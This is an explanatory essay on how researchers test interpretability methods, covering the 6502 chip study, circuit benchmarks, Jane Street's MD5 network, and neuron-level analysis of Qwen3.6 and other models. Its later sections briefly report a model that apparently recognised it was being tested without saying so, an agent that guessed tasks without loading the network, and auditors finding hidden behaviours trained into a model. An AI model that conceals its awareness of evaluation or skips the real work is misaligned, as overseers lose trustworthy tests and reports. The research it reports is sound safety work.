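The researchers first disabled transistors, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 stopped all three games and 186 stopped exactly one. The 186 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, and a different set of games would probably have produced a different list. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might mistakenly conclude that some cells were specific to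 Donkey Kong.

Neuroscientists also look for what makes a neuron fire. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the count with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to a particular brightness, but none of the five they examined has a direct role in setting the brightness. Brightness and the processor's workload probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

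The third analysis looked for transistors that switched on together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but predictions that assumed independence were badly wrong for larger groups. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in groups of neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce this pattern even though they interact in a very simple way, so finding it does little to narrow down the possible explanations.

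Averaging the activity in different areas of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves, but they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another. The method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of calculations. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method did not detect that the accumulator also affects the other registers.

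Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed all the transistors together using dimension reduction, which approximates many changing signals by combining a few underlying patterns. They used six patterns and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but neither explains how the chip adds. They also needed the list of known signals to recognise the patterns, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

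The simulation already recorded the state of every transistor, so more data would not have solved the problem. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more by running a program that repeated a single calculation. They could also have searched for adders if they had started from a theory that processors contain them.

### How Visual6502 recovered the circuit

The simulation was possible only because Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman had already recovered the chip's circuit in a project called Visual6502. Engineers had laid out the 6502 by hand, and *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the paper designs are long gone. Asking the designers wouldn't have been enough either. A member of the Visual6502 team told Archaeology magazine, in *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*, that few people remember exactly what they did 30 years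 ago.

The team removed the chip's casing with acid and photographed the surface, then stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. They traced the outline of every wire and conducting region from these images. Simple rules turn such outlines into a circuit. For example, a transistor forms where a certain kind of wire crosses a conducting region of silicon. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, report only eight errors among more than 20,000 components. They corrected all eight while tracing, and the simulation worked as soon as they finished.

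They succeeded because they knew from the start that transistors were the right units to look for. They also knew what a transistor looks like and how layers connect, so they could apply the same rules across the whole chip without knowing what any part was for. But a list of transistors doesn't explain how the chip adds. To explain that, an engineer has to group transistors into gates and gates into larger circuits such as an adder, moving up through levels of description like those Intel's engineers use.

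Jonas and Kording had the same list and tried an algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections. It picked out groups that store data and groups that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. This was a step towards the engineer's description, but the algorithm could not combine the groups into anything like an adder.

### Is a brain enough like a processor?

Some neuroscientists loved this work when Eric Jonas presented it at a workshop, while others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A processor can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections between neurons. Brains also vary their responses and have spare circuits that can take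 over from damaged ones. They evolved to be good at particular tasks, such as recognising an angry face, so a method that fails on a processor might still work on a brain.

Sejnowski's point about software weakens the experiment with disabled transistors. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, so there is no reason to expect any part of the processor to be specific to it. A brain area, however, might specialise in a skill if learning that skill has changed the area's connections. The games were also a poor choice of behaviour, as Jonas and Kording partly admit. Their simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, and neuroscientists try to use tasks that involve fewer abilities.

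The other failures are harder to dismiss. The link between transistors and brightness was misleading because two things changed together, and that can happen in a brain too. Jonas and Kording also argue that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to study. The chip has only one kind of transistor, which always behaves the same way, and researchers can record or change any transistor.

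Like a brain, a trained neural network has no separate program, because its training is stored in its connections, but researchers can record and change every part of it, as they can with the 6502. Neural networks would therefore be a better test than the chip for methods meant to explain neural networks, if somebody can build some whose workings are known.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Ordinary training doesn't provide an answer that researchers can check their explanations of a model against. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls the lack of a reliable answer a "persistent methodological bottleneck" for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often look for a circuit, the set of parts that together produce one behaviour, but according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to prove that a circuit found in an ordinary language model is correct.

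Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the algorithm first. The tool Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Tracr's weights look very different from those of a trained network, so InterpBench provides a collection of networks trained to carry out the same steps with more natural weights.

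*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these networks to test AI agents. One network reads a sequence and calculates what fraction of the items so far are the letter x. Given "c, x, a", it should produce 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One part marks each x, and a later part averages the marks. The researchers told the agents which parts mattered, but the agents had to work out what each part did by observing it, proposing an explanation, and testing that explanation by changing the part's activity.

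The best agent chose the right label from five options, such as "indicator" and "aggregator", for 79% of the parts. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. Another agent correctly described what the whole network did in 83% of cases. The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted what they had observed, but then designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. When Khan and colleagues let Claude Code work without their fixed procedure, it changed the network's activity to test its explanation in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

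These circuits have about two parts on average, far fewer than many in real models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also calls such tasks relatively simple because people write the circuits by hand. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong. Gemini often treated a part as helping to produce the answer because the part's activity matched it, the same mistake that the brightness test can lead to. The correct answers for this circuit came from the researchers' own experiments, so they are less certain than those for the built networks.

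Other tests check whether a method finds the right units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something meaningful, such as legal language. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each sample was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 features, and some features were much more common than others. The team then tested four autoencoder designs.

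A common measure of success is how much of the variation in the data a design accounts for, and all four designs accounted for about 71%. But three had recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth had recovered 43%, so the measure didn't show which design had found more. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none, so rare features weren't the only problem.

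Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models, but fixed some components at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be explained, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and did about as well as normal ones on two other standard tests. Some versions could still turn each feature up to 37 degrees from its random direction, which left room for learning and weakens the comparison somewhat. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

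Researchers have also begun to check the tests themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses an artificial model with 16,384 known features to check whether better autoencoders get higher benchmark scores. *Sparse Transformer* moves from artificial data to language models in which a fixed number of neurons are active at a time. Researchers can compare these neurons with the features their methods find, though they still have to work out what each neuron is for.

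### Jane Street's puzzle network

The trading firm Jane Street published a much larger network with a built-in algorithm and invited people to work out what the algorithm did. The network accepted up to 55 characters of text and gave the same output for almost everything people typed. Jane Street says it had about 2,500 linear layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. An independent solution, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), gives the number as 2,721.

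A university student named Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have designed the network by hand. He started with the last two layers, which compare 16 numbers with 16 stored targets. If *v* is one of the numbers and *x* is its target, the layers calculate:

ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

ReLU replaces any negative number with 0. Suppose the target is 199. If *v* is 199, the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If *v* is 200, the result is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and any other whole number except 199 also gives 0. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all 16 numbers match their targets.

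Alex then had to find a text that would produce those 16 numbers. He spent hours tracing connections by hand, but there were too many. Next he turned the network into a set of equations and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy every equation. The solver ran without finishing. He noticed that many units only copied a value from one layer to the next, so he merged them, along with other duplicates. This cut about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He worked out the range of values each unit could take and tried another kind of solver, which reduced the problem to 20,000 true-or-false variables and then stalled.

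Alex then considered what a puzzle designer would have built. A calculation that was easy to run but hard to reverse would explain why the solvers had failed. Hash functions, which turn any text into a number of fixed length, have this property. The pattern of layer widths also repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function that works in repeated blocks. He typed in some text, calculated several common hashes of it separately, and found that one of them, MD5, matched the numbers near the end of the network.

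The network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days matching groups of neurons to the variables in MD5, and traced the error to a circuit in the first seven layers that stored the text's length incorrectly. He hoped the mistake was a deliberate clue, but Jane Street told him it was an accident. "The network calculates MD5" was a good explanation of the inputs he had first tried, but it wasn't true for all inputs. He could find the exact fault only because he knew how a correct MD5 calculation works.

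Even a complete explanation would not have revealed the text that triggered a positive output, because nobody has a practical way to run MD5 backwards, so Alex had to guess. The puzzle contained hints that the answer was two lowercase English words, and he had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words. With a longer list he found "bitter lesson", the title of an essay about AI by Rich Sutton. Knowing the function helped, because he could test each guess with a short MD5 program instead of running the whole network. But if Jane Street had chosen 20 random letters, there would have been about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities, far too many to try.

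### Wrong units or too many parts

Jonas and Kording's methods failed mainly because they used the wrong units. An engineer can work through a chip with 3,510 transistors once the transistors are grouped into gates and registers. Testing more games might have shortened the list of supposed Donkey Kong transistors but would not have explained what any of them did. The autoencoders that missed equally common features had the same problem, since the features they learned described the data fairly well but were not the ones that had produced it.

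Jane Street's network was too large for Alex to trace by hand. Merging the copies helped, and recognising MD5 helped far more, because a programmer can write MD5 in about a page. With the right units, most of the network's size no longer mattered. But even a better description of the network would not have reduced the number of possible triggers.

Someone who knows about adders or hash functions can recognise one in an unfamiliar system. But nobody designed the parts of a trained language model, or those of the minimal cell, so researchers first have to find out whether the model has comparable units.

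## Qwen3.6: reading a language model neuron by neuron

Neurons are the obvious units to try in a language model. Each is a hidden unit that produces one number for every token (a word or piece of a word). Most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers spent years looking for better units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. A month later, his colleagues published tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do.

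### What a neuron computes

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention first copies information between tokens, for example from a name to a later "she". The neurons then process each token's list separately and add their results to it.

In Qwen3.6 and many other recent models, a neuron first calculates two weighted sums of the numbers in the list, which researchers call the gate and the up value. The neuron's activation is then:

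SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the gate is 3 and the up value is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the gate is −3 and the up value is still 2, the activation is about −0.3, so the neuron is nearly off. If the gate is 3 and the up value is −2, the activation is about −5.7. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its two poles, and often study them separately because they can do different jobs.

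Each neuron also has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the token's list, so the activation only determines how much of the vector the neuron adds or subtracts. Later layers use the updated list, and after the last layer the model predicts the next token from it.

### Why neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts

Researchers usually study a neuron by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages where the neuron fires, meaning its activation is far from zero. The results were often baffling. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that web browsers send to websites. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

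Their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Korean | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. If the text is about cats, the activations are 1 and 0. Cats then score 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which the later layer can treat as absent. If the text is about both cats and cars, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts score only 0.5. If all three concepts appear together, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. The method therefore works only if the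 concepts rarely appear together, as is true of most concepts. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for far more combinations that hardly interfere with each other.

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts only because the network happened to arrange them this way, and many other arrangements would have worked equally well. Someone who studied that neuron alone might look for a connection between the concepts that doesn't exist. If real networks store concepts like this, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study how the network uses them.

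### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which the previous section tested on artificial data, are the best-known way to do this. The autoencoder takes the activity at one point in the model, converts it into a much longer list of features, and tries to rebuild the original activity from them. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the features)

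The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features at a time. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between them. If the two-neuron layer above contains three concepts that rarely appear together, the description with the lowest total loss should use one feature for each concept.

An early autoencoder turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

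But this leaves researchers with more parts to study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders at 26 points in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Together, the autoencoders have 425,984 features, while the model has 239,616 neurons. When the researchers changed an input, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features changed.

The features also leave out some of the model's activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activity at a single point with an autoencoder's version usually made a model predict only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds back whatever the autoencoders missed, which keeps the model's answers the same but leaves the missing part unexplained.

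Tracing how features lead to an answer was also slow. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method found for a single prompt, even one with only tens of words.

### Letting AI describe the neurons

Large models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so in 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI automated the work. One language model wrote a description of a neuron based on passages where the neuron fired. A model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations.

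Few of the descriptions were good. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic had a person score neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not think of any explanation.

By 2024 researchers had used AI to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On a sample that people had also described, the AI descriptions scored slightly higher, 0.61 against 0.55. AI had therefore removed most of the human labour, but it was still unclear whether the neurons had simple functions.

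### Cammarata's argument

Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples, including those he helped find. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the same model in 2019. Information about cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and they thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

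He then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to such networks, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, neurons covered broader concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car that a larger network would separate. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

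For language models, the main evidence in his essay is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an older model than the one his colleagues tested. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to perform tasks related to its first one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

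This explanation could be too flexible, because with enough steps you can connect almost any two things, just as a biologist can call any unexpected gene peripheral. But researchers can test it by watching a neuron during training, since the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. Cammarata reports that they did in every case he checked.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages, so including weak activations makes it seem less specialised. An automated tool reported that this neuron also had unrelated jobs, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata warns against relying too much on any single score and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

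Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem with judging neurons only by the text that makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, although the automated description of when it fires does not mention John. In the cases the researchers sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

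### The tests on Qwen3.6

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons Qwen3.6 needs at once, how many jobs each one has, and whether short descriptions can predict what it does. Qwen3.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of the neurons in each layer are divided into groups called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few of these experts. Another group, the shared expert, processes every token.

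For the first test, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer and increased the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss were 2, a typical probability would be 13.5%, and a 2.9% increase in loss would reduce it to 12.8%.

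A different set of neurons is strong on each token, so this does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. The average can also hide large errors on a few tokens, perhaps including the one that determines whether a long calculation is right. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, because even a small increase in loss can cancel out a good deal of training.

For the second test, the team traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the firings that had similar connections. Most neurons had only one group, or had one group that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron whose main role involves Colorado also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. This method depends less on anyone's opinion about which topics are related, although someone still has to decide how similar two sets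 of connections must be to be grouped together.

The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which the team checked in several ways. In the simplest check, a judge model received a description and a passage of text and predicted whether the neuron would fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages.

Random passages are easy to rule out. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can reject a cake recipe, but a passage about Utah would be a better test of whether the description is precise. The accuracy could also be misleading for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose one fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether it fires or not. The judge would identify 95 of the 100 passages but also wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

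A harder check tested whether a description could stand in for the neuron itself. The team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its activations with ones a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be repaired, the predicted activations would repair about 58.

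This check covers only strong activations. The paper reports that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations, so the team had a good reason to concentrate on those. But checking one neuron at a time doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. Each description would be slightly wrong, and later neurons would receive all the errors.

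The descriptions also helped a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, because the text was new. But the descriptions could still be incomplete. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, text about Colorado could break the record even if the description left out tornadoes.

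### Larger models use more neurons

In November 2026 a group called InnerAtom repeated the first test on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed each model the same 2.9% increase in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

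| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The test is slightly stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss, which makes a 2.9% increase smaller in absolute terms. That is unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference. The results show that "sparse" can still mean hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, but they don't contradict Goodfire's claim that individual neurons have clear functions.

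InnerAtom also found that Qwen3.6 looks less sparse when the analysis includes the shared expert, which Goodfire had left unchanged. Goodfire's rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, about 12% are enough to stay within the same increase in loss.

The router may make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly cookery text to one expert, a neuron there may seem to respond only to cookery because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, InnerAtom grouped the same tokens by similarity, using a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. InnerAtom has not yet run this test on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

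### Unfamiliar text

A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the text that matters most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted to look inside models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. The post proposes trying Goodfire's methods on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

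Intel's engineers had a similar problem when they chose which cases to simulate, but they had a specification of the correct result, whereas nobody has one for how a neuron should respond to nonsense text. If a description fails on such text, researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether the description was wrong from the start or the neuron has another function that didn't show up in ordinary text.

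### How much do researchers understand?

Cammarata's essay drew enormous attention, and some well-known researchers thought people were making too much of it. MIT Technology Review collected their reactions, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

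Potts has also defended the field, writing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that its successes were increasing quickly and complaining that outsiders often dismissed it. He made his comment about the essay before Goodfire published its tests on Qwen3.6. Those tests are much more than a hunch, but they don't fully answer his second point.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they are about different things. Someone could know the main job of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain how the model solves a particular problem. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand, so Hilton's figure is best treated as a judgment. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and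 what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

### How neurons act together

When a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", labels might show that one of its neurons responds to Texas and another to capital cities. To explain the answer, you also need to know that Dallas led to Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together led to Austin. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced these steps through features in one of their models. When they replaced the features for Texas with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

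In November 2025, a year before Goodfire's tests, the research lab Transluce published work on tracing circuits through neurons instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits made of neurons performed as well as circuits of the same size made of autoencoder features. They also used neurons to reproduce findings from Anthropic's work. Researchers can therefore trace a circuit without first training an autoencoder or losing whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

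A traced circuit shows how the model handled one prompt or one kind of task. The same fact may also reach the answer by other routes. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. The makers of the minimal cell had the same problem with pairs of genes that did the same job. Labeling each neuron doesn't show which others can take over from it.

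The labels are already useful without a full account of the circuits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by what they respond to and what they add detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Changing neurons' activations steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. As with Casgevy, a person can deliberately change one part and check the result without understanding everything else.

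Other researchers describe a model's activity as a whole. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn a token's list of numbers into a written description, and another to rebuild the numbers from that description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so. Each description takes seconds to read and combines the effects of many neurons, but it covers the model's state at only one point and does not explain which neurons produced it. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the team had to confirm its findings with other methods.

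Goodfire's labels contain more information than Visual6502's list of transistors, because you can't learn a transistor's job from its type. But engineers explain the 6502 through larger parts, such as its adder. Researchers have traced some circuits in language models but have not found a comparable set of parts that covers a whole model. Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Even if every label were correct, a person would still have to work out how thousands of labelled neurons produced an answer, and how attention moved information between them.

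## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers who want to explain how Qwen3.6's neurons work together can look at what helped in the other cases. People who managed to explain, check or repair a large system usually had some of these:

- reliable interfaces between the parts
- a specification of the whole system
- an independent checker, meaning a test of a claim that did not rest on the judgment of whoever made it
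- cheap experiments, which let people change a part and see the result quickly

The classification of finite simple groups has two rows in the table, because Lean changed most of its entries. Linux and seL4 also differ enough to need a row each.

| Case | Reliable interfaces | Specification | Independent checker | Cheap experiments | People and years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 named people, 19 months |
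| Classification, on paper | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | About 100 authors, several decades |
| Classification, in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents, 24 days |
| Core i7 execution cluster | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | About 20 person-years |
| Linux kernel | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 3,021 developers for one version, 35 years so far |
| seL4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 person-years for the first proof |
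| Minimal cell | No | No | Partly | Partly | Several laboratories, 10 years since syn3.0 |
| Human genome | No | No | Partly | Partly | Many groups, 16 years from first association to Casgevy |
| 6502 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 people to recover the circuit |
| Qwen3.6 | No | No | Partly | Yes | One company's researchers and AI agents, in 2026 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Core i7 has only a partial specification because Intel's manual defines the result of each instruction but not its timing, which Spectre exploited. Linux has good interfaces in principle, but a faulty driver can still overwrite memory that belongs to another part of the system. Its fuzzer is a partial checker because it detects crashes but misses most wrong answers. The referees for the classification on paper were independent but overlooked Walter's mistake.

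In biology, researchers can tell that a shortened genome works if the cell grows, but growth doesn't confirm that their explanation of the genome is right. They can edit blood cells in a dish but not a growing child, so the human genome is rated "partly" for experiments. It could arguably be rated "partly" for interfaces too, because of the enhancer that Casgevy edits, but there was no guarantee that such a convenient target would exist.

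Predicting the next token is a precise training goal, but it doesn't specify what people want from a language model, because a model that met it perfectly would reproduce every mistake in its training text. Goodfire's test, which replaces a neuron's activations with predicted ones, is a partial checker because it covers only strong activations on text the team chose.

The amount of work does not explain the differences. Twenty person-years were enough to prove seL4 correct, while far more work on the human genome has left most associations without a known mechanism. Qwen3.6's entries match those of the cell and the genome, except that experiments on it are cheap. The "no" for interfaces is the entry most open to dispute, because a trained network might have separable parts that nobody designed.

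### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who later ran the chess experiments with William Chase, thought that most complex systems have such parts, whether or not anyone designed them. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes systems built in levels, where each part has parts of its own. Cells form tissues, which form organs, and sentences form paragraphs, which form chapters. Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why levels are so common.

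Hora and Tempus both make watches with about 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and if he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus has about a 0.004% chance (0.99<sup>1000</sup>) of finishing each watch he starts, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption. Hora has about a 90% chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) of finishing each subassembly he starts, and he loses about five parts' worth of work per interruption. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself). Simon estimated from these figures that Tempus takes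 about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

That estimate understates Hora's time a little, because it counts only five parts for every attempt, although most attempts succeed and take ten. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000. At a minute per part, Hora needs about 20 hours to finish a watch, and Tempus needs more than four years.

Levels also add work. Stern (2010), in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, points out that without interruptions Hora would take 1,110 minutes and Tempus 1,000, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies. If the chance of an interruption were 0.1% instead of 1%, Hora would be only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus.

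Simon applied the story to evolution. Complex forms appear much sooner if there are stable simpler forms along the way, so most complex things that have had time to evolve should have levels. Problem solving can speed up in the same way when partial progress is detectable. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would take about 50 billion billion tries to open on average, but only 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Jane Street's network was like a safe without clicks, because MD5 gives no sign that a guess is nearly right.

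### Strong links inside, weak links outside

Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours each room has an even temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

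You can write this as a table of numbers *r*<sub>ij</sub>, each the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The number is large if the two cubicles share a partition, small if a wall between rooms separates them, and zero if they do not touch. Because little heat crosses the walls, you can work out what happens in one room over a few hours while ignoring the others. Over a few days, you need only one thermometer per room, because the other rooms respond only to its average temperature.

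Few possible tables have this pattern, but Simon thought that many natural systems do, and that this is a large part of why people can understand them. Complex systems without levels might "escape our observation and our understanding", because explaining them would mean following every interaction among their smallest parts. He left open whether most of the world is built in levels or only looks that way because people fail to notice the rest. He also warned that a system can look more complicated than it is until someone finds the right way to describe it.

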